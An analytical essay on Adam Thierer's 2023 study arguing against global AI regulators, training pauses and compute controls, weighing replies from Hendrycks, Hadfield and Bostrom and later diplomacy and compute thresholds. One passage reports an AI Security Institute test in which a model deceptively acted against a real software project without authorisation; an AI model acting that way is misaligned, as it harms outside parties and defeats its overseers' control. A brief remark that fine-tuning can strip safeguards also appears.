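# Adam Thierer's 2023 case against global AI licensing, compute controls and pauses, and the replies to it

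## The study, the proposals it answers and its test for precaution

Adam Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* is a 31-page policy study about how governments should deal with the possibility that artificial intelligence will endanger humanity. Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. R Street published the study in June 2023, just over six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Thierer argues that a worldwide AI regulator would probably fail, and that agreed halts to development would fail too, because states that distrust each other will not give up a technology their rivals are pursuing. He also thinks the attempt would do harm, since it could block useful inventions, curtail liberty or set nations against each other. He would rather rely on constant dialogue among governments and developers,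 voluntary norms and existing bodies.

Thierer uses "existential risk" to mean a risk to the continued existence of humanity, and he wants to keep the term for that. Much of his disagreement with other writers on AI is about how loosely they use it.

### From draft to study

The study was the last in a trilogy on AI governance that Thierer wrote for R Street in 2023. In March he argued that policy should start from a general freedom to develop AI. In April he described how developers could build safety into their systems by flexible, decentralised methods. In June he applied the same outlook to international policy, but the core of that study came from a 17-page draft chapter he had circulated in 2022 for a book on AI governance. The chapter was aimed at Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had discussed global surveillance as a defence against catastrophic technologies.

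Thierer changed some of his claims between the draft and the final version. In the draft's takeaways, he wrote that blocking innovation and scientific progress would be the greatest existential risk of all, which ranked it above even extinction by machine. In the final takeaways, he makes the weaker claim that blocking them "will give rise to significant existential risks", because society would lose technologies that reduce dangers it already faces. In the body of the final version, however, he still identifies efforts to avoid risk altogether as "the greatest of all risks".

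Another revision made Thierer's argument much broader. He predicted in the draft that no major power would agree to forgo offensive military AI, and in the study that none would agree to forgo developing "its algorithmic capabilities", military or otherwise. The later prediction covers the general-purpose models that had become the subject of public argument by the spring of 2023.

### The proposals

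Thierer was answering a cluster of proposals, most of them only weeks old when he wrote:

- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter in March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, replied in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that the world should shut development down; by Thierer's account he was ready to consider airstrikes on data centres.
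- Other commentators wanted a cap on the size or power of the models that a developer could build without a regulator's prior approval.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, remarked in an interview that the issues probably needed a global regulatory body.
- Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith had proposed an International AI Organization in 2018, as a worldwide regulatory authority.

A six-month halt at a handful of laboratories would be far less disruptive than a shutdown with military enforcement, and an objection that defeats Yudkowsky's plan may not defeat a size cap. Thierer nonetheless asks the same two questions about all these proposals: how practical is global control, and could the effort to impose it create different and even bigger existential risks? He discusses Bostrom at the greatest length because, he says, most advocates of global control stay vague, while Bostrom set out five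 specific measures that current discussions keep returning to.

### Who has to prove what

The dispute rests on a choice about who bears the burden of proof. Under *permissionless innovation*, people may develop and use a technology unless someone shows a specific harm. Under the *precautionary principle*, the technology is restricted until the developer or a regulator has shown it to be safe. Thierer's example of the precautionary principle is a proposal by the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale to treat AI systems as unlawful by default. A developer would have to show that a system is harmless, and certify this or obtain approval, before putting it into use.

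Thierer objects that the harm done by refusing permission is hard to see, because nobody misses a product that never existed or counts the jobs it would have created. His deeper objection is that people learn how to make a technology work, and how to make it safe, by trying it, failing and adjusting, so a rule that forbids trying it also prevents this learning. He cites J. Storrs Hall, who contends that half a century of regulation in the United States wrecked this process for nuclear technology, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

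Thierer still accepts precautionary restraints in some cases. As a test, he writes that they are "most justifiable" against a harm that is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening" to people's lives or bodies.

The test's strictness depends on how one reads the "or" in its list of six grounds. If any one ground is enough, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, passes easily, because a machine that wiped out humanity would be catastrophic and irreversible by definition. If a harm has to meet all six, hardly anything passes before it has begun to happen. The fairest reading of "most justifiable" is probably a sliding scale, on which each further ground strengthens the case. But Thierer does not say how many grounds are enough or how to weigh them against each other, so two people could accept the test and still disagree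 about the important cases.

Thierer's own examples help show how he applies his test. He accepts that pervasive automated policing with facial recognition may call for precaution, so a danger can meet his standard without being existential. He also writes that "some degree" of precautionary regulation may be necessary for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He says everyone would agree that their risks are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic". He thus relies on three of his six grounds, without finding that the harm is highly probable. He then qualifies the concession because much of the progress in this field comes from civilian work on products such as self-driving cars and household robots, which a rule against the weapons may also restrict.

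Thierer never applies the six grounds in his test to superintelligence. Instead, he contrasts it with drones and other robotic weapons, which are artifacts, "both tangible and trackable", whereas code is intangible information. He concludes that efforts to govern superintelligence are far more open-ended and ambitious. In the test, however, "tangible" describes the harm, while here it describes the object a regulator would have to find. Software has no physical form, yet a program that disables a hospital's equipment does harm as tangible as any drone's. The difficulty of tracking code is a good reason to doubt that a rule would work, but it doesn't make the danger smaller. The case for treating superintelligence differently therefore has to rest on the remaining grounds, that the harm is neither highly probable nor immediate. Thierer believes this, but he mostly asserts it rather than arguing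 for it.

### Trial and error

Bostrom directly challenges the argument from learning. In a 2002 paper that Thierer quotes, he wrote that "[o]ur approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error". People can make aircraft safer after a crash that kills hundreds, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. If some technologies carry that kind of risk, permissionless innovation is the wrong default for them, however well it has worked for others.

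Thierer reports Bostrom's view that halting technological development would require something close to ending inventive activity worldwide. Instead of a halt, Bostrom proposed limited restrictions under a principle he called *differential technological development*, which means slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it. He conceded that this would be hard to carry out but thought it worth attempting, if only to buy time. Thierer sees the same logic in the Future of Life Institute's letter.

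Thierer responds in part by alleging *threat inflation*, a term he takes from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who use it for attempts to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". He argues that if every new technology is treated as an existential threat, the public will grow numb to the few that deserve alarm, and attention and money will go to the wrong places. He adds that defining a risk requires first defining harm, and that governments will disagree about harm. His example is the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration tried to set up in 2022, prompting a furious argument over what officials would count as disinformation.

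This complaint is fair when applied to the people it describes. Thierer's main example is a book that calls large technology companies an existential threat. The complaint does not apply to Bostrom, who was writing about extinction all along. The disinformation example does not apply to extinction either, because people disagree about false speech when they value speech differently, and there is no comparable dispute over whether the death of everyone would be a harm.

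Thierer does not keep to his own definition either. He asks others to reserve "existential risk" for threats to human survival, but he applies it himself to problems with their remedies. He lists two "key AI existential risks": whether anyone can meaningfully control computing power, and mass surveillance. The first is a difficulty for regulators. The second is a threat to freedom, and he quotes with approval an analyst who calls global totalitarianism an existential risk in itself. That claim fits Bostrom's wider definition, which includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. It does not fit Thierer's, since people can live under tyranny for a very long time.

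Thierer also argues that those who foresee catastrophe fail to appreciate how much limited knowledge and resources hamper any forecast of where a technology will go. He cites Bertrand Russell as a cautionary example. In 1951 Russell predicted that human life would end before the century was out unless a single world government held all the major weapons of war. No such government formed, and the catastrophe did not happen.

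Humanity's survival in one case is weak evidence, because nobody would be left to cite the case if humanity had died out. Thierer also concedes that nobody can measure how much of the good outcome with nuclear and chemical weapons came from international efforts and how much came from the weapons being expensive to make. Ignorance about the future doesn't justify a low estimate of danger any more than a high one.

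The main disagreement is about how to treat a small probability of an enormous loss. Suppose one technology has a one per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and another is certain to kill a thousand. Someone who multiplies probability by loss will worry far more about the first, because its expected toll is 80 million deaths. But only the second meets a test that requires harm to be "highly probable" before anyone acts.

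Thierer could reply, with some force, that nobody knows where the one per cent comes from. If a large enough imagined disaster can justify any restriction, the method will justify restrictions without end, and those restrictions also harm people. He makes a related point by repeating a line from his earlier book, that a society which bases its policy on worst-case scenarios will never see the best-case ones. The reply supports demanding evidence before accepting burdensome measures. It is much weaker against light ones, and the 2023 proposals included measures of both kinds, some of them ruinous.

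### "Very hypothetical"

A search on the study's title turns up no published point-by-point rebuttal. The closest is an online panel held three months later, on 14 September 2023, by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. Brookings published the transcript as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Two panellists who favour more oversight, Gillian Hadfield and Dan Hendrycks, answered Thierer directly, and the economist Anton Korinek moderated. Hadfield, a lawyer and economist, directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, which had published a one-sentence statement that year ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. None of them mentioned the study, so they were replying to Thierer's position as he put it that afternoon, which was close to what he had written but more heated.

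He told the panel that advocates of global control were replacing a "very hypothetical" existential risk from AI with a "very real" one, totalitarian control of technology. He called for attention to actual harms rather than ideas from science fiction.

Hadfield agreed with a good deal of this. She did not want to rush into licensing, and she said that nobody yet knew which safeguards to require. But she took that uncertainty as a reason to find out more, and she proposed to begin by having developers register their largest models. For the first time in history, she argued, academics could not reproduce or test an important technology in their own laboratories, because private companies held it, and government could see very little of it. Thierer replied that he could think of no technology that people had studied or vetted more thoroughly before its wide release, and he urged the panel not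 to treat innovation as guilty until proven innocent. The two claims are compatible. By 2023 a great many people had written about the dangers of AI in general, but very few outside the companies could examine a particular frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. That lack of access matters more for Thierer's test, which requires judging whether a harm is probable or immediate.

Hendrycks spent most of his reply on chips and on whether rival states could cooperate. Earlier in the session, he had ranked the dangers by urgency, putting deliberate misuse and competitive pressure ahead of accidents and "rogue" AI for the next few years. He and Thierer therefore disagreed less in 2023 about the timing of the danger from rogue AI than the tone of the debate suggested.

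Some AI behaviour that could be called "hypothetical" in 2023 has since occurred. In October 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that a model had acted against a real software project without authorisation during a test that July, though it caused no real-world harm. In its *Incident Report*, published soon after the event, AISI wrote that this kind of deception, which arose unprompted as the model pursued its task, had until recently been largely theoretical. The test conditions were unusual, with open internet access and some safety filters off, and AISI could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

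Thierer could fairly cite part of this episode in support of his case. Testers ran a trial, something went wrong on a small scale, people caught it, and the institute tightened its procedures, which is how learning by error is supposed to work. But he can no longer call the behaviour at the root of the worry hypothetical, since an AI system did take harmful action against outsiders in pursuit of a goal its operators set. By his own test, that danger has become more tangible and more immediate. The idea that it could lead to the end of humanity remains conjecture, though Bostrom says no one can safely wait for a trial to settle that question.

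## Would states agree to a pause and keep to it?

If people cannot afford to learn about a danger by trial and error, the obvious remedy is to stop before the trial. Thierer thinks that no such stop is available. In his takeaways he calls pauses and bans "largely futile", and his argument for this runs as follows:

1. The major powers distrust each other, and AI will not change that.
2. A government will not halt its own work while a rival may be advancing, openly or in secret.
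3. A treaty cannot restrain a state that signs and cheats, or a terrorist group that never signs.
4. A pause would therefore stop only those who honour it, and development would continue elsewhere.
5. A state that honoured it would then be at the mercy of those that had not.

He calls the last step *risk substitution*, a term from the policy scholars John Graham and Jonathan Wiener for replacing one bad outcome with another in the same population. He forecasts both that governments will not sign a pause and that signing one would not help, and these two claims need different evidence.

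### Refusal and cheating

Thierer predicts that states would not agree to a pause, and he cites weapons they have declined to give up. More than 30 countries stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning landmines, including the United States, China, Russia, India and both Koreas. Russia has said it would not comply with a ban on killer robots. The United States prefers a code of conduct for them, and Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom also oppose a ban.

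The landmine treaty is a weaker precedent for an AI pause than the number of holdouts suggests. Most countries joined it, and it does some good without the rest because every army that gives up mines leaves fewer in the ground. A pause on frontier AI would achieve very little without the United States and China. But mines and armed drones are useful to whoever owns them, so neither case shows how a government would treat a technology that it believed might kill its owner.

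His main example of cheating is the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and immediately began a huge secret programme to make the weapons it had renounced. South Africa and Iraq ignored the convention too. At the Brookings panel, Thierer called bioweapons the "easiest and best analog" for AI, ahead of nuclear technology. But he writes in the study that the convention lacks any real enforcement mechanism. The Soviet case is therefore strong evidence about how states treat promises that nobody checks, but much weaker evidence about how they would behave under a treaty with inspectors.

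Thierer's nuclear examples do involve inspectors. In 2003 North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In early 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported that ten drums holding about 2.5 tons of natural uranium had gone missing in Libya. Thierer argues that if physical materials are this hard to control, algorithms can hardly be easier.

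The Libyan example is weak. Forces in eastern Libya said within days that they had found the drums near the site, and natural uranium needs much more processing before anyone can make a bomb from it. The world also learned of the loss because inspectors had a record of what should have been there. North Korea is a much better example, since it left the treaty and built the bomb, and nobody stopped it.

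Thierer himself gives the best figure against his case. The world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 by the time he wrote, a fall of nearly four fifths. He says this shows an effective international effort, though he adds that the expense of such weapons may be part of the reason. Expense is a good explanation of why few states build a bomb, but a weaker one of why two states dismantled most of the tens of thousands they had already paid for. The end of the Cold War surely contributed to those cuts.

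Nuclear arms cuts are a limited model for an AI pause. The superpowers made them after each had built enough weapons to destroy the other, whereas advocates of a pause want states to stop before dangerous AI exists. Nuclear history provides less evidence about whether states would do that.

### What inspectors have managed

Thierer suggests that nuclear treaties might serve as models for limiting the trade in killer robots, and cites Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He does not report Baker's findings, which bear directly on his next section, where he discusses cheating.

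Baker examined three kinds of nuclear agreement. Under non-proliferation treaties, states declare their nuclear material, inspectors measure it and watch the facilities, and national intelligence agencies pass on tips about undeclared sites. Under the stricter American-Russian treaties, each side reported the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other checked by satellite and site visits. For test bans, an international network of 300 stations monitors for explosions and samples the air.

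The strongest widely used verification system of each kind had "zero known major failures". Each faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation and detected them all. Earlier and weaker systems did fail. Inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. Governments then tightened the rules. Each of these secret programmes was discovered, by inspectors or others, or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

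The record covers only known violations, so a perfectly hidden one would not appear in it, and a handful of attempts is a small sample. Still, some treaties have caught cheats, so it is wrong to claim that they cannot. The successful systems grew out of failures like the ones Thierer lists.

Baker's optimism about an AI treaty depends on first developing ways to inspect AI hardware without exposing secrets, and on preparing a limited system that governments could expand quickly if they had the political will. He also thinks that states would accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security concerns them less. He considers verification problems but no other reason that talks might collapse.

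Thierer cites a more pessimistic view from Paul Christiano, who then headed the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. By Thierer's account, Christiano wrote in 2022 that "Don't build powerful AI systems" is a hard policy to achieve, because it needs the kind of geopolitical effort that typically fails even when the stakes are clearer and the temptation to defect is smaller. His judgement should be taken seriously because he fears the technology himself, but a low chance of success does not make an attempt futile. Governments can open talks without halting any AI work, and they can write a treaty that takes effect only once every leading AI power has joined, so that no country has to stop if others refuse.

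Bertrand Russell's failed forecast of 1951 fits this reading better than it fits Thierer's. The major powers avoided catastrophe through deterrence, luck and partial treaties, without the world government that Russell thought essential. He wrongly thought that only total control could help, and people who dismiss a limited pause because it would fall short of that are making a similar mistake.

### Who is left exposed

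Thierer quotes official support for the fear of exposure. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, concluded that human operators could not defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles without AI of their own.

This is a good argument against a country disarming alone. It has less force against a pause on *training* more capable models, because states could still use the systems they already have, including for defence. The risk Thierer describes is real, but its size would depend on how far a rival could get before inspectors caught it cheating. A rival that gained a month would pose a modest threat, while one that reached superintelligence undetected could pose a decisive one.

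Thierer also expects that if treaties fail, some governments will act alone or in small groups, as the United States and Israel probably did with Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plants. Sabotage could slow a rival's AI programme, but it could also provoke a war. That risk comes with enforcing a pause by force, but also with having no agreement, since Thierer expects sabotage because effective alternatives are lacking.

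Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an extreme form of enforcement. In his *Time* essay, he asked governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Thierer overstates this when he writes that Yudkowsky suggested airstrikes on data centres, "potentially even with nuclear weapons". Yudkowsky did not propose using nuclear weapons in the attack. His plan is still only a little less alarming than Thierer's version of it, and Thierer's worry about substituting one catastrophe for another applies to it in full.

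### A catastrophe that reaches everyone

Dan Hendrycks gave the main reply at the Brookings panel, before Thierer had spoken. He described competition among AI companies as a *collective action problem*, in which each party would prefer that all show restraint but loses if it does so alone. He said developers know they are cutting corners and would rather not, but each fears that caution would hand the lead to someone less scrupulous. His example was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with a stronger focus on safety but which ended up behaving fairly similarly to OpenAI under the same pressure. He compared this with nuclear stockpiles, which grow even though nobody wants them to be enormous. The usual solution is coordination, first within countries and then between them.

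Thierer then told the panel that he did not believe China would take part honestly, and that Vladimir Putin would not join talks at all. Hendrycks replied that an engineered pandemic, an attack on critical infrastructure or the loss of control over military AI would harm every country, so even rivals who distrust each other have some interests in common. He granted that agreement on smaller risks would be hard, but said of the largest, "We shouldn't assume the worst at the outset", because the gains from coordination would be so great.

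Whether a government would do better by halting depends heavily on what it believes about the risk of catastrophe and the value of leadership, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose it values its present position at 1, being the sole leader in safe superintelligence at W, and a catastrophe at zero. Let p be the chance it assigns to going ahead ending in catastrophe. If its rival has halted, going ahead has an expected value of (1 − p) × W and halting has a value of 1, so the government does better by halting when p is above 1 − 1/W. That threshold is 20 per cent if it values leadership a quarter more than its present position, and 90 per cent if it values leadership ten times as much.

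When the risk is above that threshold, two rivals both want a mutual halt and lack only confidence that the other has stopped, which inspectors can provide. Below it, each would cheat if it could, so inspectors would need the threat of punishment behind them. If the rival will race regardless, a government that holds back still faces the risk the rival creates, and also loses the race. Thierer expects states to race because he regards catastrophe as very hypothetical, while Hendrycks expects them to have a shared interest because he takes the danger seriously. Much of their disagreement about diplomacy therefore comes from disagreeing about the risk, or at least about what governments will come to believe about it.

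The prize matters as much as the risk, and it could be immense. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. He is not replying to Thierer, whose main target was Bostrom's earlier work. He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400. W is then 35, and building it at once is better than never building it unless the risk of universal death is above roughly 97 per cent. If superintelligence would raise the average only from 40 years to 60, the threshold drops to 33 per cent.

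A government that reasoned this way would be very hard to persuade to give up superintelligence for good. It might still agree to wait. Bostrom works out the best delay when safety research steadily lowers the risk:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here t* is the number of years to wait, p₀ is the risk of catastrophe at the start, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a fifth each year, the best wait is about three years. If it starts at 5 per cent, the best wait is zero. Long delays make sense only when the risk is very high and research reduces it at a moderate pace.

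### Short pauses and how they could backfire

Asking rivals to trust each other for a year or two is less demanding than asking them to do so forever. Yet people who fear AI have disagreed about whether even a limited pause is wise. In a written debate among them in autumn 2023, which did not concern Thierer's study, nobody volunteered to defend the simple six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested. Companies would probably need that long to prepare their next large models anyway. Some participants wanted a pause just before AI became dangerous, others wanted one until regulators were ready, and others wanted to stop indefinitely. They also drew opposite lessons from nuclear history, with one side stressing that many countries had built the bomb and the other that treaties had kept the number lower than it would have been.

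Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, and several match Thierer's fears. Signatories could cheat through covert programmes, work could move to less cooperative states, and the enforcement system could become totalitarian. He adds that even without cheating, if chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ends, which would give everyone less time to adapt than steady progress would.

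He thinks a pause would do most good late, when a system exists and researchers can test it. In the simplest version, which needs no treaty, the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions and resumes when a competitor catches up. But he measures present leads in months, so this would not provide much time. He also sketches a pact for use if American and Chinese projects are level when they are close to building dangerous systems. Both sides would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

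Thierer's argument is weakest against a pact of this kind, which would not need every nation's consent and would expire before a small state or a terrorist group could plausibly catch up. Representative Ted Lieu told the Brookings audience in 2023 that very few companies and countries could build the largest models. The two governments would still have to want such a pact at the same time, and Thierer's doubts about that remain reasonable.

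People who want AI to slow down have also criticised Bostrom's paper. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, reads it as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading has some basis, since Bostrom wants to move quickly towards the capability and slow down only near the end, but he says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. The paper also leaves out future generations, who have the most to lose from extinction. Other defenders of a pause argued in 2026 that its purpose is to buy time to improve matters, and that political opinion is changing too fast to treat today's reluctance as fixed.

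### The diplomacy of 2026

By December 2026 no major power had agreed to stop training frontier models, so Thierer's central forecast has held for three and a half years. The steps they have agreed to also look much like what he recommended. In the study he praised the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow and urged constant communication about AI. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

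Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay under human control. Thierer had observed the same pattern in February 2023, when more than 60 countries, including the US and China, endorsed a statement on military AI vague enough for each to interpret as it liked. Still, China did join the talks, which he had doubted it would do. Nobody can yet say whether it is acting in good faith, because neither side has promised anything that an inspector could check.

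Wider efforts have produced less. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed it.

The best evidence for Hendrycks comes from inside the companies. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown two months later. People in a collective action problem could be expected to make such requests, because they want restraint and cannot achieve it by themselves. The letter asked for the means to make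 a halt possible, rather than for an immediate halt. That is close to the preparation that Baker thought an AI treaty would need.

Governments have not yet shown that they share the employees' view. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on them to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, by November 2027, as Al Jazeera (November 2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

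## Can computing power be controlled, and at what cost to liberty?

Any agreement to limit AI needs something that inspectors can count, and the usual candidate is *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train and run their models. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that someone has to make, sell and install. Thierer doubts that anyone can meaningfully control them, and he fears that trying would lead to worldwide surveillance. He could be right about both, because governments could monitor people intrusively and still fail to control the chips.

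### Bostrom's five measures

Thierer examines the problem through five measures that he takes from Bostrom:

1. Stop dangerous information from spreading.
2. Restrict access to the necessary materials, instruments and infrastructure.
3. Deter wrongdoers by raising their chance of getting caught.
4. Take more care and assess risks more thoroughly.
5. Set up surveillance and enforcement that can intercept destructive acts.

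Thierer rejects surveillance as "highly unworkable and dangerous". He thinks restricting materials, deterring wrongdoers and taking more care might have merit against killer robots. He does not separately assess suppressing information, but he warns elsewhere that treaties on technologies with both civilian and military uses could restrict too much communication and knowledge.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom set out the five measures for a wider purpose. He was asking what could protect civilisation from any invention that would devastate it by default. His leading example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nobody could lock up those materials, and a few people would use the bomb whatever the punishment. He argues that only constant surveillance could stop them. He pictures everyone wearing a device whose cameras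 and microphones feed an AI monitor, and estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than one per cent of world output.

Thierer writes that Bostrom admits the dangers of mass surveillance but suggests that saving humanity is worth the sacrifice. Thierer is right that Bostrom leans towards surveillance, but he presents a conditional argument as a recommendation. Bostrom "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and says only that his analysis gives one reason for stronger surveillance, which other reasons could outweigh. Still, he sees a case for building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, because it would take years to build and might be needed within days. He calls the danger of doing so "turnkey totalitarianism", and thinks it might be worth accepting.

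Bostrom also thinks restricting materials works well against some threats but fails when the ingredients are already everywhere. He would begin with partial measures, such as tracking key laboratory equipment and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. By his reasoning, the need for mass surveillance depends on whether the ingredients of dangerous AI are scarce, like uranium, or common, like glass. He mentions AI as a possible cause of arms races between states, and thinks domestic surveillance could make such races worse.

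### Uranium or glass

Thierer argues that computing power would be hard to control. He grants that AI needs physical machines but stresses that the code at its core is intangible. He cites a 2016 article by Edward Moore Geist, which observed that people could do AI research at home on standard consumer hardware. He also quotes John Villasenor of Brookings, who wrote that data and computing power are "readily accessible" and have almost endless uses that no moratorium would forbid. Meanwhile, governments were paying for more capacity. American agencies allocated $1.7 billion to AI research in the 2022 fiscal year, about three times the 2018 figure, and Britain announced £900 million for computing facilities that included a supercomputer for large AI models. Thierer concludes that governments will ignore calls to restrict their total computing capacity.

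The spending is good evidence that governments want AI, but they can promote a technology and police it at the same time. Thierer notes that even the IAEA, which inspects nuclear facilities, has a mission to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy. A limit on training also doesn't require a country to own fewer chips. The pause the Future of Life Institute requested would have left the same machines free for other work.

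Geist's observation holds for AI research in general, but not for training a frontier model. Representative Ted Lieu told the Brookings audience that ChatGPT had needed about 25,000 very expensive chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips.

At the panel, Thierer added that he had seen no workable threshold. People had suggested limits based on a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), tokens (the fragments of text it learns from) or computing speed, and he could not see how anyone would enforce such a limit internationally. He wanted regulators to judge what AI systems do rather than what goes into them. Hendrycks replied that compute is an input, but one that "strongly predicts the outputs", and that the United States has substantial influence over the supply of GPUs, the graphics processors on which developers train most large models.

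If Hendrycks is right that compute predicts what a model can do, regulators can act earlier with a rule about compute than with one about outcomes, because an inspector can see a cluster of chips before the model exists. They can't apply a rule about outcomes until there is a model, and sometimes not until it has done harm. The prediction is only rough, however, since two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

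Thierer's best example was Falcon-180B, a model with 180 billion parameters that a laboratory in the United Arab Emirates had just released for anyone to download. He said it had overtaken Meta's 70-billion-parameter model as the leading open model. He argued that the US government could perhaps control Meta but could hardly control a developer in the Emirates.

Falcon's origins weaken the example. The Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi laboratory that built it, reported training the model on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud service. Nvidia and Amazon are both American companies, so Washington could have intervened through either one. But once the laboratory had published the model, Washington could no longer recall it by controlling chips.

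### The supercomputer count

Thierer told the Brookings panel that China had 227 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States only 118, and said these figures had come out a couple of weeks earlier. They match those TOP500 (2019), which ranks these machines, published in November 2019. The list current when he spoke had 150 American systems and 134 Chinese ones, according to TOP500's *Frontier Remains Sole Exaflop Machine and Retains Top Spot*. The Chinese figure may be too low, since insideHPC's *New TOP500 HPC List* (2023) cautioned that there had been gaps in China's submissions for several years.

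Even the old figures showed the United States ahead of China in computing power. In 2019 American machines accounted for 37.8 per cent of the Top500 list's total performance and Chinese machines for 31.9 per cent. Most of the Chinese systems belonged to web and cloud businesses, according to HPCwire's *Top500 US Maintains Performance Lead Arm Tops Green500* (2019).

Hendrycks did not dispute the numbers, but replied that they presumably described machines built on CPUs, ordinary processors that matter little for AI, and that the United States dominated in GPUs. He was broadly right about the list. Only 145 of the 500 systems in 2019 had *accelerators*, additional chips such as GPUs that speed up heavy calculation, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2023) put the number at 184 by June 2023. But these totals cannot confirm American dominance, because they do not show which countries owned the accelerated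 machines.

### How many chips?

A rough calculation shows how far frontier training is from a home computer. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) that has to finish in 90 days. The number of chips it needs is

N = C / (s × u × T)

where C is the number of operations, s is the peak speed of one chip, u is the fraction of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and T is the time in seconds, here about 7.8 million. Nvidia's specifications give a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for the H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, in a number format common in AI training. For the RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card from the same year, they give about 1.65 × 10¹⁴. If developers achieve 40 per cent of the peak, the results are as follows:

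| Training run | H100 chips for 90 days | RTX 4090 cards for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 325 | 1,950 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,250 | 19,500 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,500 | 195,000 |

The figures for consumer cards are optimistic, because chips must exchange data constantly during training and home internet connections are slow. If cards in separate homes ran at only 10 per cent of their peak speed, the largest training run would need about 780,000 of them. A hobbyist could not assemble that many, and a government that tried to would attract attention.

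The same arithmetic shows that a count of supercomputers says little about frontier AI. All 500 machines on the November 2019 list had a combined speed of 1.65 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they would have needed nearly two years to perform 10²⁶ operations. This comparison somewhat understates their capacity for AI training, because the ranking test uses more precise arithmetic than AI training does, and many chips work faster at lower precision.

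For the largest runs, then, chips resemble uranium more than glass. But the calculation covers only training a capable model from scratch with today's methods. Algorithms improve, so the same ability takes fewer operations each year. If the number of operations halved annually, then in less than seven years a developer could match the 10²⁶ run with about 325 H100s. Faster chips would reduce the number of chips needed further.

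A developer can also start from somebody else's work. *Fine-tuning* gives a finished model a little extra training, which may be enough to remove its safeguards. *Distillation* trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on some of what the original developer paid for. In September 2026, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

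### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have since settled on the kind of metric that Thierer could not find in 2023, the total number of operations used to train a model. President Biden's October 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have had extra safety duties since August 2025, unless they can show that a model does not pose the risks those duties address. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

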